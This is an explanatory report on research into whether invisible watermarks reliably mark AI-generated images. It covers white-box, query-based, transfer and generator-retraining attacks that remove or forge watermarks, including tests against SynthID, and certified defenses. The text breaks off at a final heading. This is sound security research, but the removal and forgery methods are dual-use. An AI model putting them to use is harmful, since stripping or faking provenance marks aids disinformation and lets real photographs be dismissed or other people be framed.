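# Neil Zhenqiang Gong's research on the robustness of watermarks for AI-generated content

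## How a watermark identifies an image as AI-generated

Neil Zhenqiang Gong is a computer security researcher at Duke University. Since 2023 he and his co-authors have tested whether hidden watermarks can reliably show that an AI system made an image. Such a watermark is a signal, usually a string of bits, that software places in an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. A second program can find the signal later. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, reports that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have started to watermark their models' output, and that lawmakers in several countries have taken up the idea.

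The rival approach is the passive detector, a classifier that looks for traces of AI generation in content without a watermark, but it is prone to false alarms. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Stable Signature* that the best passive detector they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about 1 in 100 real ones. At that rate, a platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag on the order of ten million of them daily. With a watermark, providers can calculate the false alarm rate in advance and set it as low as they like.

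According to Duke University's *Neil Gong* page, Gong earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2010 and a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2015, and is now an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering. Watermarks are one part of his large body of research, much of which studies attacks on language models and on machine learning spread over many devices. His first related work was FaceGuard, a 2021 proposal to detect deepfakes by marking content in advance. His central paper on watermarks, *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023), presented WEvade, a family of attacks that remove image watermarks with changes too small to see.

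dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists the rest of the sequence under *Neil Zhenqiang Gong*. His regular co-authors are Zhengyuan Jiang, Yuepeng Hu and Moyang Guo. In 2024 the group released an attack that needs no contact with the detector (March), a method for tracing an image to the user who generated it (April), an attack on a watermark that Meta researchers had built into an image generator (May) and a benchmark for audio watermarks (June). In July it released a detector with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the detector's decision, and in November a comparison of watermarks with passive detectors. A benchmark for video watermarks followed in May 2025 and a paper on detecting AI-edited images in October. Between those two, Gong worked with Toluwani Aremu and others on defending against stolen watermarks.

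### Encoder, decoder and bit string

A watermarking method of the kind Gong's group studies has three parts. The watermark *w* is a string of *n* bits, such as 0110101. The encoder embeds *w* in an image and returns a watermarked image that looks the same as the original. The decoder takes an image and returns *n* bits.

The decoder returns *n* bits for any image, but if the image has no watermark, those bits are unrelated to *w*. The provider therefore compares the decoded bits with its true watermark, *w*, and the share that match is called the bitwise accuracy. If the true watermark is 1010101 and the decoder returns 1010111, six of seven bits match and the bitwise accuracy is about 0.86. When the bitwise accuracy exceeds a detection threshold, τ, the detector classifies the image as AI-generated.

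For about thirty years, engineers designed encoders and decoders by hand. A typical example came with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source image generator. The encoder splits the image into frequency bands, divides some of those bands into small blocks, and raises or lowers chosen frequency coefficients in each block to record a bit. The watermark is the 136-bit text "StableDiffusionV1". Jiang and colleagues generated 100 images with it, and the decoder recovered the exact text from all of them. When they saved the images as JPEGs at a quality setting of about 80, which is mild compression, the bitwise accuracy fell to around 0.5, the level expected from random guessing.

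In learned methods, two neural networks learn to embed and read the watermark. The best-known is *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), which trained an encoder and a decoder together on 10,000 photographs, with a fresh random message each time. Training penalised differences between the watermarked image and the original, and between the decoded message and the one embedded. A third network was trained to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and the encoder was also penalised whenever that network succeeded. For watermarking, the system hid 30 bits in an image of 128 by 128 pixels. In UDH, a later method that Gong's group also attacked, the encoder turns the watermark into a QR code, converts the code into a faint picture as large as the image, and adds that picture to the image pixel by pixel. Jiang and colleagues used UDH with 256 bits.

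Both methods mark an image after it has been generated, so users can skip the watermark if the code is public. Fernandez and colleagues point out that anyone running Stable Diffusion could do this by disabling a single line of source code. Their method, Stable Signature, puts the mark in the generator. They first train an encoder and decoder, as in HiDDeN, and discard the encoder. They then choose a fixed 48-bit string and retrain the last stage of the generator, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, until the decoder reads that string from the images the generator makes. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

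Gong (2024), in *Safe and Robust Generative AI*, adds a third option, which is to hide the watermark in the random seed from which generation starts. According to *MarkNull* (2026), Google DeepMind's commercially deployed SynthID adds its watermark after generation, as HiDDeN does. Where the watermark is embedded matters less for robustness than one might expect, because detection still relies on a decoder, and an attacker who can fool the decoder can evade detection however the watermark was embedded.

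### Setting the threshold

If τ is too low, the detector labels real photographs as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked images that it wrongly labels this way. Jiang and colleagues calculate this rate from one assumption, that the provider chooses each bit of its watermark independently, with equal chances of 0 and 1.

Take a photograph that no AI has touched. The decoder returns some string for it. Whatever that string is, each bit of the randomly chosen watermark agrees with it with probability one half, independently of the other bits. So the number of matches *m* follows the binomial distribution B(*n*, 0.5), exactly as the number of heads in *n* tosses does, and the false positive rate is the chance of an unusually lucky run:

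$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \Pr(m > n\tau) = \sum_{k > n\tau} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

The provider chooses the highest false positive rate it will accept and uses the smallest threshold that stays within it. For a 256-bit watermark and a limit of 1 in 10,000, Jiang and colleagues give a threshold of about 0.613. Summing the binomial terms exactly gives a slightly higher threshold. Requiring 158 matching bits gives a rate of 1.07 in 10,000, just over the limit, and requiring 159, or 62.1% of the bits, gives 0.64 in 10,000.

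There are 2³⁰ possible 30-bit watermarks, about 1.07 billion, and 31,931 of them match any given string in at least 26 places. That is about 3 in 100,000, well within the limit. If 25 matches are enough, the count rises to 174,437, or about 1.6 in 10,000, just over the limit. The detector must therefore require at least 26 matches out of 30. In the lecture slides *Evaluating the Robustness of Watermark-based Detection of AI-generated Content*, Gong (2023) states the condition as a threshold τ above 0.83, which is 25/30 rounded down. Because of the rounding, a detector with τ set to exactly 0.83 would still flag an image with only 25 matches, which scores 0.833.

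A short watermark thus needs 87% of its bits to match, while a long one can lose more than a third of its bits and still be detected, because the share of bits that match by chance varies less when there are more of them. In tests without any attack, on 100 images from each of three datasets, Jiang and colleagues found that both kinds of error stayed close to zero for any threshold between 0.7 and 0.95 with 30-bit HiDDeN, and between 0.6 and 0.99 with 256-bit UDH. Measured false positive rates followed the formula closely, but a hundred images are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, so estimates of the low rates that matter in practice rely on the formula alone.

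Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits a HiDDeN-style decoder returns for unmarked images are heavily biased and correlated with one another. The derivation still holds, but the formula averages over all the watermarks the provider might have drawn, whereas a real provider draws one and checks everyone's photographs against it. If the decoder tends to return similar strings for unmarked images, a great many of them will be flagged together if the watermark is close to those strings, and hardly any if it is far from them. Fernandez and colleagues correct the decoder's output to remove the bias and correlation before they rely on the formula. The calculation doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion's original watermark, because its text, "StableDiffusionV1", wasn't chosen at random.

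### Removal, forgery and the attacker's access

An attacker can make the detector miss a watermarked image or flag an unwatermarked one. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines both attacks in terms of a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixel values. In a removal attack, the attacker adds δ to a watermarked image so that its bitwise accuracy drops below τ. In a forgery attack, the attacker adds δ to an unwatermarked image so that its bitwise accuracy reaches τ. Gong's 2023 slides describe forgery as "technically the same" as removal, because both require finding a small change that moves the bitwise accuracy across τ.

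Removing a watermark and forging one harm different people. Removal hurts those who rely on the detector to catch AI images, including readers of a disinformation campaign, the platform that hosts it, a buyer who pays for "handmade" art, and a developer trying to keep AI-generated images out of a training set. Forgery hurts the people behind genuine content, since a forged watermark lets anyone dismiss a real and embarrassing photograph as synthetic. It can also hurt the AI provider. Zhao and colleagues write that watermarks can help settle whether a model produced harmful content attributed to it, so a forger can use a fake watermark to blame the provider. Fernandez and colleagues note that when each user has a personal watermark, a forger can frame another user.

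The difficulty of either attack depends on what the attacker can access, which depends on who runs the detector. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues considered who runs it an open question and outlined four arrangements.

| Deployment | Who holds the decoder | What an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection service run by the provider | The provider alone | Yes-or-no answers for any image; the decoder only through an insider or a breach |
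| App or browser plug-in | Every user's device | Yes-or-no answers; the decoder too, after reverse engineering |
| Public release | Everyone, along with the true watermark | The decoder outright |
| Selected third parties, such as a social network | The provider and its partners | Yes-or-no answers, slowly, by posting images and seeing which ones the platform blocks; the decoder if a partner leaks it |

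An attacker with white-box access has the watermark decoder, while one with black-box access can only submit images and see whether each is detected as watermarked. Gong's group later added a no-box setting, in which the attacker has neither kind of access. White-box access is possible in practice, since Stable Diffusion's decoder is public and private decoders could leak. As a precedent for leaks, Jiang and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA language model, which became public in 2023 through one of the outsiders Meta had shared it with.

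With a public decoder, each user may choose their own threshold, so a white-box attacker wants an image that evades detection at every threshold above 0.5. A black-box attacker wants to evade one particular detector, whose threshold the attacker doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues don't assume that either attacker knows the true watermark or has the encoder.

The table shows a trade-off for anyone who hopes the public will check images for itself, because letting more people run the detector also lets an attacker study more of it. HiDDeN provided early evidence that secrecy helps, on the related task of spotting which images carry a hidden message. Zhu and colleagues found that a standard detection tool was right 98% of the time when it had access to the trained networks, but did no better than chance when it had only five other models trained the same way from different random starting points.

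### Why learned watermarks looked robust

Before 2023, most researchers expected learned watermarks to survive the changes images undergo online, because the encoder and decoder could be trained on altered images. This field calls the method adversarial training. An extra step between the encoder and decoder crops, blurs, compresses or adds noise to each marked image. The decoder must recover the message from the altered copy, so the encoder learns to write the message in a form that survives these changes. HiDDeN's third network, which tries to detect marked images, is also called an "adversary", but its purpose is to improve image quality.

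JPEG compression is hard to include in training because neural networks learn by following gradients, which show how a small change in each setting would alter the error, and JPEG's rounding step has no useful gradient. Zhu and colleagues instead trained on an imitation of JPEG that discards the fine-detail frequencies JPEG rounds most coarsely. This raised bitwise accuracy after real JPEG compression from 50%, which is chance, to 85%. Fernandez and colleagues also found that simulating edits during training helped. In short training runs with 16-bit messages, it raised accuracy from 50% to 90% for JPEG and from 56% to 99% for images rotated by 90 degrees. Cropping did not reduce accuracy even without this training.

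This was a large improvement over hand-designed watermarks. Fernandez and colleagues cropped images to a tenth of their size and measured how much of each 48-bit watermark survived. HiDDeN kept 97% of its bits and Stable Signature kept 95%. Their version of a frequency method of the kind Stable Diffusion used kept 52%, down from 86% before any editing. At a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, Stable Signature detected 84% of the cropped images, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression.

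An average of 85% after JPEG compression is 25.5 bits out of 30, below the 26 that the detector needs. A provider using HiDDeN with the limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore miss a good share of compressed images, even if no one had attacked them. Zhu and colleagues found that their learned method did much better than Digimarc, a commercial watermark, against heavy cropping but worse against blurring and compression.

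The larger gap was that the tests relied on alterations like cropping, blurring and compression, which take no knowledge of the decoder to apply. Adversarial training prepares a watermark for the alterations its designers included, but an attacker can look for others. Fernandez and colleagues had already warned in March 2023 that the decoder should stay private, having found that someone who has it can erase the watermark with less damage to the image. Zhu and colleagues built HiDDeN on the discovery that changes invisible to people can alter a neural network's output. They used that sensitivity to write messages, but the decoder is just as sensitive to changes made by someone else.

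## Attacks that remove the watermark

WEvade, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in November 2023, removes the watermark by exploiting the decoder's sensitivity. It has one version for attackers who have the decoder and another for attackers who can only query the detector. Perturbation size here is the largest change to any pixel value, as a fraction of the range from 0 to 255, so a perturbation of 0.02 changes no pixel value by more than 5.

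### With the decoder

An attacker with access to the decoder can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move each decoded bit. An obvious attack is to find the smallest perturbation that flips every bit. This lowers the bitwise accuracy of an image from, for example, 0.95 to 0.05, so a detector that only checks whether the accuracy exceeds τ does not detect the watermark.

But flipping every bit can also be detected. An ordinary photograph matches the watermark in about half its bits, so an accuracy of 0.05 is as suspicious as one of 0.95. Jiang and colleagues proposed a double-tail detector, which flags an image if its accuracy is above τ or below 1 − τ. They proved that it catches every image altered this way if it could detect the image before the attack. Checking both ends doubles the false positive rate at a given threshold, so the threshold must rise slightly, from about 0.613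 to 0.621 for a 256-bit watermark. A provider with a 30-bit watermark can keep its threshold of 26 matches, because only about 6 in 100,000 unmarked photographs would have at least 26 matches or at most 4.

WEvade's stronger version aims for the middle. The attacker picks a random string of *n* bits and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the decoder return it, with at most a fraction ε of the bits wrong. A random string matches any true watermark in about half its places, so the detector sees what looks like an image that never had a watermark. Jiang and colleagues proved that the chance of evading the double-tail detector is at least

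$$2P(\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)n\rfloor)-1$$

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of at most *t* heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin, and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof has two steps. The number of matches between the random string and the true watermark follows the coin-toss distribution. The decoded string differs from the random string in at most ε*n* places, so its own number of matches can differ from that count by at most ε*n*.

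Their HiDDeN experiments use *n* = 30 and ε = 0.01. At τ = 0.83, (0.83 − 0.01) × 30 is 24.6, which rounds down to 24. The chance of at most 24 heads in 30 tosses is 0.99984, so the attack succeeds with probability at least 0.9997. At τ = 0.6, the same steps give at most 17 heads, which has a chance of 0.819, so the attack succeeds with probability at least about 0.64.

The lower figure doesn't help a provider much, because lowering the threshold to catch more attacked images flags real photographs at the same rate. One wrong bit in 30 is an error of 3.3%, so with ε = 0.01 the decoder must return the random string exactly. The attacked image then evades detection exactly as often as a real photograph does. At τ = 0.6 that is about 80% of the time (the bound is lower because of rounding), and the detector wrongly flags the other 20% of real photographs.

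The theorem applies once the attacker has found a suitable perturbation, but it doesn't limit the perturbation's size. To measure that size, Jiang and colleagues trained watermarks on 10,000 images from each of three public datasets (COCO, ImageNet and Conceptual Captions) and attacked 100 test images from each, all 128 by 128 pixels. The evasion rates were close to the bound, and the perturbations were too small to see. JPEG compression, noise, blur and brightness changes never evaded the detector when their perturbations were no larger than WEvade's.

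Adversarial training only partly helped. Jiang and colleagues retrained HiDDeN on examples that included images altered by WEvade. The attack then needed larger perturbations, but the images still looked good. It succeeded as often as before, because the bound doesn't depend on how the provider trained the decoder. Retraining also weakened the watermark. Before any attack, the average bitwise accuracy was about 0.87, or 26 of 30 bits. This barely meets the minimum required for detection, so the detector would miss many unaltered watermarked images.

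### With yes-or-no answers only

An attacker without access to the decoder might train a substitute with the same public method and attack that, hoping the same perturbation also fools the real decoder. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, the evasion rate fell to zero as they lowered the detection threshold. Separately trained decoders return different strings for the same image, so a perturbation that scrambles one decoder's output may leave the other's largely unchanged.

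Querying the real detector worked much better. The attacker starts from a version of the image that already evades detection, such as a heavily compressed copy, and moves it back towards the original in steps that keep it undetected. This approach adapts HopSkipJump, an earlier attack on image classifiers. The adapted attack always evades the queried detector by construction, so its usefulness depends on how much visible damage remains.

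On COCO images, with up to 30 queries per image and τ = 0.83, the average perturbation was 0.032, or about 8 levels out of 255. Ordinary edits evaded detection nearly every time only with far larger perturbations: 0.109 for random noise, 0.211 for JPEG compression, 0.395 for blur and 0.439 for brightness and contrast. The double-tail detector gave no extra protection, since the attacker responds only to the detector's outputs. Adversarial training raised the number of queries needed to reach a given perturbation, but a moderate number was still enough.

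The attacker has to repeat the queries for every image, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits large-scale use. A provider could also restrict how often anyone may query its detector, and queries through a social network are slow. These obstacles hinder someone who wants to remove watermarks from thousands of images much more than someone who needs only a few dozen queries for a single fake news photograph.

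### With no access at all

Keeping the detector private would stop the queries, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* that an attacker can still succeed with many substitutes, even though a single substitute had failed. They trained up to 100 watermarking models, each on a different random sample of images, and looked for one perturbation that changed the output of all of them. A perturbation that fools many different decoders is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

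They pushed each substitute's output towards the opposite of the string it had first decoded, because the bits that are easiest to flip then flip first, which keeps the perturbation smaller. They stopped early to avoid flipping so many bits that a double-tail detector would flag the image. Averaging separate perturbations computed for each substitute failed because it destroyed the patterns that made each perturbation effective.

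The substitutes were trained on DALL-E 2 images, while the target watermarks were trained and tested on images from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Against a target with the same type of neural network and the same watermark length, 40 substitutes achieved 100% evasion with an average perturbation of 0.09. A target with a different type of network required 60 substitutes and a perturbation of 0.14. With 100 substitutes, evasion exceeded 85% for every network type and watermark length tested, while most earlier transfer attacks achieved 0%.

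Hu and colleagues then attacked five watermarking methods with a mix of substitutes, half based on HiDDeN and half on StegaStamp, another learned watermark. More than 77% of the attacked images evaded detection under each method, including two with certified robustness. The attack's perturbations were larger than those two methods' proofs covered, so the result didn't contradict the proofs.

However, all five targets were closely related to the substitutes. Four were HiDDeN, StegaStamp and a certified version of each, and the fifth, Stable Signature, uses a HiDDeN decoder. The attack also worked on the kind of hand-designed watermark that Stable Diffusion used, but needed more substitutes to do so. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's effect on an entirely new design is unclear, and suggest that providers develop such designs and keep them confidential.

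An attacker without access also loses some image quality. The average perturbation was below 0.25, which allows changes of up to 64 levels, compared with about 8 in the query attack. The altered images averaged above 0.92 on a standard similarity score where 1 means identical. Training the substitutes took 6.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each image then took about three minutes.

Hu and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the chance that each decoded bit still matches the true watermark. The bounds are more useful for explaining the results than for predicting them, because calculating them required measuring how closely the substitutes' outputs tracked the target's, which an attacker without access to the target couldn't do. If the target's watermark is longer than the substitutes', the bounds for the extra bits are 0 and 1, so they give no information about those bits.

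### Removing the watermark from the generator

When a developer releases an image generator for anyone to download, an attacker can remove the watermark from the model itself. Stable Signature, which was designed for such generators, builds the watermark into the model's final stage. Its designers tried to remove the watermark by retraining that stage, but this badly damaged the images, so they concluded that the watermark was robust.

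Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, found a less damaging way to retrain the generator's final stage. They took 4,000 ordinary photographs and estimated the internal representation from which the generator would produce each one. They then retrained the final stage to turn each representation back into its unwatermarked photograph, with extra penalties for lost detail. They tested the result on 100 new images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. More than 94% evaded detection, and the average bitwise accuracy fell below 66%, while the detection threshold was 77%.

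The retraining took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor when the attacker had the generator's encoder, a component that converts pictures into internal representations and is separate from the watermark encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public. An attacker without the encoder must search for each representation, and the work took about six days (8,778 minutes). Developers can withhold the encoder, since generating images from text doesn't require it, but that only delays the attack. Every image the altered model makes afterwards is free of the watermark without further work, and one person could share the model with everyone else.

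White-box WEvade also worked on Stable Signature's images and changed them less, but it took about 11 minutes per image. At that speed, an attacker who has the generator's encoder would save time by retraining the generator if they want two or more images. Without the encoder, retraining is quicker only beyond about 809 images. Hu and colleagues call designing a robust watermark for open-source generators "an open challenge". Developers who keep their model on their own servers don't face the retraining attack.

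### Newer watermarks

The 2023 experiments used small images and watermarking methods from 2018 and 2020, so better watermarks might have resisted removal. A competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested this on a larger scale. According to the organisers' *A technical report on “erasing the invisible”*, 298 teams made 2,722 submissions against recent watermarks. On average, the top five teams in each of two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images while keeping image quality high, and a winning entry reached 95.7%. However, contestants received real-time feedback, which an attacker without access to a detector wouldn't have.

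In *MarkNull*, a Canadian team compared attacks on nine watermarks in 2026, using 100 images of 512 by 512 pixels for each. Their own attack needs no access to the detector. It uses a public image generator to estimate the random noise from which an image began, then adjusts the image's internal representation until it no longer correlates with that noise, while keeping the picture looking similar. A faster version, MarkNull-A, takes half a second per image.

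The table gives results for some of the attacks. Eight of the nine watermarks carry a string of bits, so random guessing would give 50%. The quality score combines several standard measures and is averaged over all nine watermarks. The last column gives results from a separate test on Google's SynthID.

| Attack | Bits still correct | Image quality (higher is better) | Removal from 20 SynthID images |
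|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93.9% | not given | not tested |
| Reconstruction with a compression network | 80.2% | 3.42 | 0% |
| Reconstruction with a diffusion model | 78.8% | 3.78 | 100% |
| UnMarker, which optimises the image directly | 91.8% | 3.02 | 100% |
| NFPA, which redraws the image like the next frame of a video | 57.5% | 1.58 | 100% |
| Imprint, which adjusts the internal representation | 57.4% | 3.14 | 100% |
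| MarkNull | 53.1% | 3.93 | 100% |
| MarkNull-A | 57.1% | 3.91 | 100% |

Newer watermarks do survive ordinary edits, as the JPEG result shows, and some resist attacks that defeat others. NFPA and Imprint had already brought bit accuracy close to chance, so MarkNull's main advance is in image quality. MarkNull's average bit accuracy also makes the attack look slightly more effective than it was, because results above and below 50% cancel out. Bit accuracy for individual watermarks ranged from 42% to 65%. The detector for the ninth watermark, Tree-Ring, reports only whether the watermark is present, and it still detected the watermark in 43% of the images after MarkNull's attack.

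Another attack adds a second watermark on top of the first and needs little more than public watermarking software. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tested whether eight watermarks survived this attack, using six possible second watermarks and two datasets, for 96 combinations in total. For watermarks added after generation, applying the same method again with a new message usually did the most damage. It reduced detection of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal to almost zero. For Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, which mark the image during generation, adding ZoDiac as the second watermark also reduced detection to almost zero.

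ZoDiac and another method, RoSteALS, held up best, and no second watermark pushed their detection rate below 50%. Bulychev and colleagues also trained a classifier that identified, with 88% to 95% accuracy, which method had marked an image, so an attacker doesn't need to know the method in advance. The combined attack cut bit accuracy by 25% to 48%. But in its most effective form, the attacker needs the same watermarking software as the victim, so a provider that keeps its encoder private is less exposed.

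### SynthID

SynthID is the most important of these watermarks to test because it is in commercial use and its design is private. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that a version available to Google DeepMind's partners outperformed other watermarks added after generation in image quality and robustness to common image changes. Learned watermarks had also passed similar tests before WEvade, so the result doesn't show how well SynthID would withstand a deliberate attack.

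*MarkNull* tested nine attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator and used Google's Gemini chatbot to check whether each image still had the watermark. Eight of the attacks removed it from all 20 images. The ninth, reconstruction with a compression network, removed it from none, which at least shows that Gemini could still find the watermark in altered images.

This is good evidence that SynthID is vulnerable to attackers who have no access to its decoder, but the sample is too small to estimate the removal rate precisely. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 86%. Gemini's answers are also an indirect measure, because the team couldn't run the detector itself or see how close each image came to the detection threshold.

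### Traces of removal

Removing a watermark may leave detectable traces in the image. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate classifier to recognise the output of each of six removal methods, including UnMarker and NFPA. Each classifier detected at least 99% of the processed images, with a false positive rate of about 1%.

They then checked 750 images, 150 from each of five methods, against three requirements: the watermark had to be gone, the image had to stay close to the original, and the classifier had to fail to flag it. Only one image met all three. One method removed the watermark from only one of its 150 images, and another usually changed the picture too much. UnMarker removed the watermark from all 150 of its images and kept them all close to the original, but the classifier flagged every one.

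These classifiers are passive detectors, and a false positive rate of 1% is too high for a large platform that checks every image. When Goonatilake and Ateniese allowed only 1 false alarm per 1,000 images, an earlier version of their UnMarker classifier caught 98% of unaltered outputs but only 28% after JPEG compression at quality 85. Platforms often compress the images people share. A positive result shows only that someone processed the image, since real photographs put through the same software can carry the same traces.

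Each classifier was trained on examples of the removal method it was meant to detect, and the study didn't test whether it would recognise an unfamiliar one. Attackers can also adapt. For one method, Goonatilake and Ateniese altered the outputs so that 99.97% fell below the classifier's default threshold, but a newly trained classifier could again distinguish them from clean images. They proved that removal without traces is possible under idealised assumptions, but they don't know how to build such a method for real generators. The study didn't cover WEvade or the transfer attack, so it doesn't show whether the attacks from Gong's group leave similar traces.

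## Forged watermarks, certified robustness and tracing images to users

A method that removes watermarks can usually forge them too, because both attacks steer the decoder's output towards a chosen string. The white-box version of WEvade removes a watermark by aiming for a random string. To forge one, the attacker runs the same search on a real photograph but aims for the true watermark. The forger must know the watermark, but anyone who has the decoder can read it from a marked image.

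The query attack can also be run in reverse to forge a watermark. The forger starts from a watermarked image and moves it towards the chosen photograph, keeping only the steps after which the detector still classifies it as watermarked. JPEG compression, an ordinary edit, can damage a watermark, but Jiang and colleagues found that it couldn't forge one.

Adversarial training had failed to stop WEvade, and in 2023 Jiang and colleagues suggested detectors with provable guarantees as future work. A year later, Jiang and colleagues presented one in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* at the ECCV computer-vision conference. The detector's guarantee covers both watermark removal and forgery, and it holds even if the attacker knows the true watermark, the encoder, the decoder and how the detector works.

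### A detector with a guarantee

The method, randomized smoothing, leaves the encoder alone and changes only how the detector reads an image. The detector makes many copies of the image and shifts every pixel value in each copy by a random amount with standard deviation σ. It then decodes all the copies and combines the results. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of combining them:

- **Bit by bit.** The copies vote on each bit. The larger the majority, the larger the perturbation needed to overturn it, so the lower bound on accuracy counts only the correct bits whose majorities are safe.
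- **As a set of labels.** Each position in the string is a label, and an image "has" the label if that bit is 1. An earlier theorem from Gong's group limits how many correct labels an attacker can dislodge.
- **By the median.** The detector calculates the bitwise accuracy of each copy and takes the median, without settling on a single decoded string.

In the median version, an attacker removes a watermark by pushing the median below the threshold, so at least half of the noisy copies of the attacked image must fall below it. Let *R* be the size of the attack, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The attack shifts all the noisy copies by *R* in one direction, and the noise along that direction has standard deviation σ. If *R* is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack largely overlap. So if at least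 half of the copies are below the threshold after the attack, a fair share must have been below it before.

That share is at least Φ(−*R*/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *Q*(*p*) is the accuracy at the *p* quantile of the noisy copies of the original image, then for every attack smaller than *R*:

$$Q\big(\Phi(-R/\sigma)\big)\;\le\;\text{median accuracy after the attack}\;\le\;Q\big(\Phi(R/\sigma)\big)$$

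When *R* equals σ, the bounds are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 90% of the noisy copies of a watermarked image match the watermark in at least 26 of 30 bits, the 16th percentile is at least 0.867. This is above the threshold of 0.83, so no perturbation smaller than σ can remove the watermark. If the 84th percentile for an unmarked photograph is below the threshold, no perturbation smaller than σ can forge a watermark in it.

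Jiang and colleagues applied this to HiDDeN with 30-bit watermarks, using images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. For each generator they trained on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000 more, along with 1,000 images not made by AI, all 128 by 128 pixels. They set σ to 0.1 and made 10,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate the bounds with 99.9% confidence.

They measured success by certified error rates. At a given *R*, the certified miss rate is the share of watermarked images whose lower bound is below the threshold, and the certified false alarm rate is the share of unmarked images whose upper bound reaches it. No attack smaller than *R* can push the actual error rates above these. Both certified rates grow with *R*, and the median version had the lowest rates of the three versions. The bit-by-bit version adds up the worst case for each bit, although a single perturbation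 may not be able to cause them all at once. The median version handles the bits together, so it accounts for their correlations.

Training HiDDeN on noisy images made the certified miss rate much lower and the false alarm rate slightly lower, with almost no loss of image quality. The detector's noise level, σ, also matters. If σ is too small, even a small attack is large compared with it, and if σ is too large, the decoder can't read the watermark.

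### How much the guarantee covers

The table gives the requirements for a guarantee against removal at several values of *R*, with σ at 0.1. These figures follow from the formula above and the size of the test images. The paper doesn't give its scale for pixel values, so the calculation uses an assumed range of 0 to 1. If values run from −1 to 1, the changes in the second column are half as large.

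| *R* | Average change per pixel value, in levels out of 255 | Noisy copies that may fall below the threshold | Fewest copies needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 15.9% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 301 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.13% | 5,114 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.003% | about 218,000 |

These changes are tiny. An image of this size has 49,152 pixel values, so an *R* of 0.3 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0014, or a third of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so they can't store a change that small. Rounding to whole levels when saving an image produces a perturbation of about 0.25 by itself.

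Deliberate attacks make far larger changes. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, tested attacks that use a diffusion model to regenerate a watermarked image. The average distortion they measured would correspond to an *R* of roughly 9 to 22 for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or about 30 to 75 times 0.3. The guarantee also covers only changes added to pixel values, a limit that *Position* (2025) describes for randomized smoothing in general. Rotating or cropping an image moves its content, which changes most pixel values even if the picture looks much the same.

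The smoothed detector does better in practice than the proof guarantees. Jiang and colleagues compressed watermarked Stable Diffusion images with JPEG at quality settings from 99 down to 20. The smoothed detector missed almost none of them, while the miss rate of the ordinary HiDDeN detector rose to 25%. WEvade's query attack still removed every watermark, but needed larger perturbations. It failed to forge watermarks at the usual threshold of 0.83, and Jiang and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.63 to study forgery. At that setting, a 30-bit detector would flag at least a tenth of ordinary photographs. These results are encouraging, but they cover only particular attacks, and a better attack could still succeed.

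In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved an impossibility theorem that might seem to rule out any such guarantee. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without badly reducing the output's quality, and they show that no watermark can be strong under certain assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge how well an output answers the original prompt, and to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving that quality. These changes must also be varied enough to eventually reach the whole range of good outputs.

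The attacker makes one small change after another and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the output is close to a random choice among the good answers to the prompt. Few of those answers carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would raise too many false alarms. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which watermark the provider uses.

The theorem doesn't contradict the certified detector because the attacker's output can be far from the original image, well outside *R*. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark "weak" if it resists only a specified set of changes, and they allow for one that survives any change below a certain size. The certified watermark is weak in this sense. The theorem is also limited for images because the attacker ends up with only an equally good answer to the prompt. That is enough for someone who wants any convincing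 picture of a flood, but not for someone who needs to keep one particular picture.

Extending the guarantee to a larger *R* soon requires far more copies. At σ = 0.1, 10,000 copies can't certify an *R* beyond about 0.32, even if the decoder reads every copy correctly. Reaching 0.5 would take about 24 million. To save computing time, Jiang and colleagues used only 100 copies in their attack tests, which is enough to estimate a median but not to certify an *R* above 0.15. A platform that receives a billion images a day would have to run ten trillion decodings a day to test 10,000 copies of each. A provider could limit the computation by certifying its own images once, when it generates them. But protection against forgery depends on the upper bounds for other people's photographs, which the provider may never have seen.

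### One watermark per user

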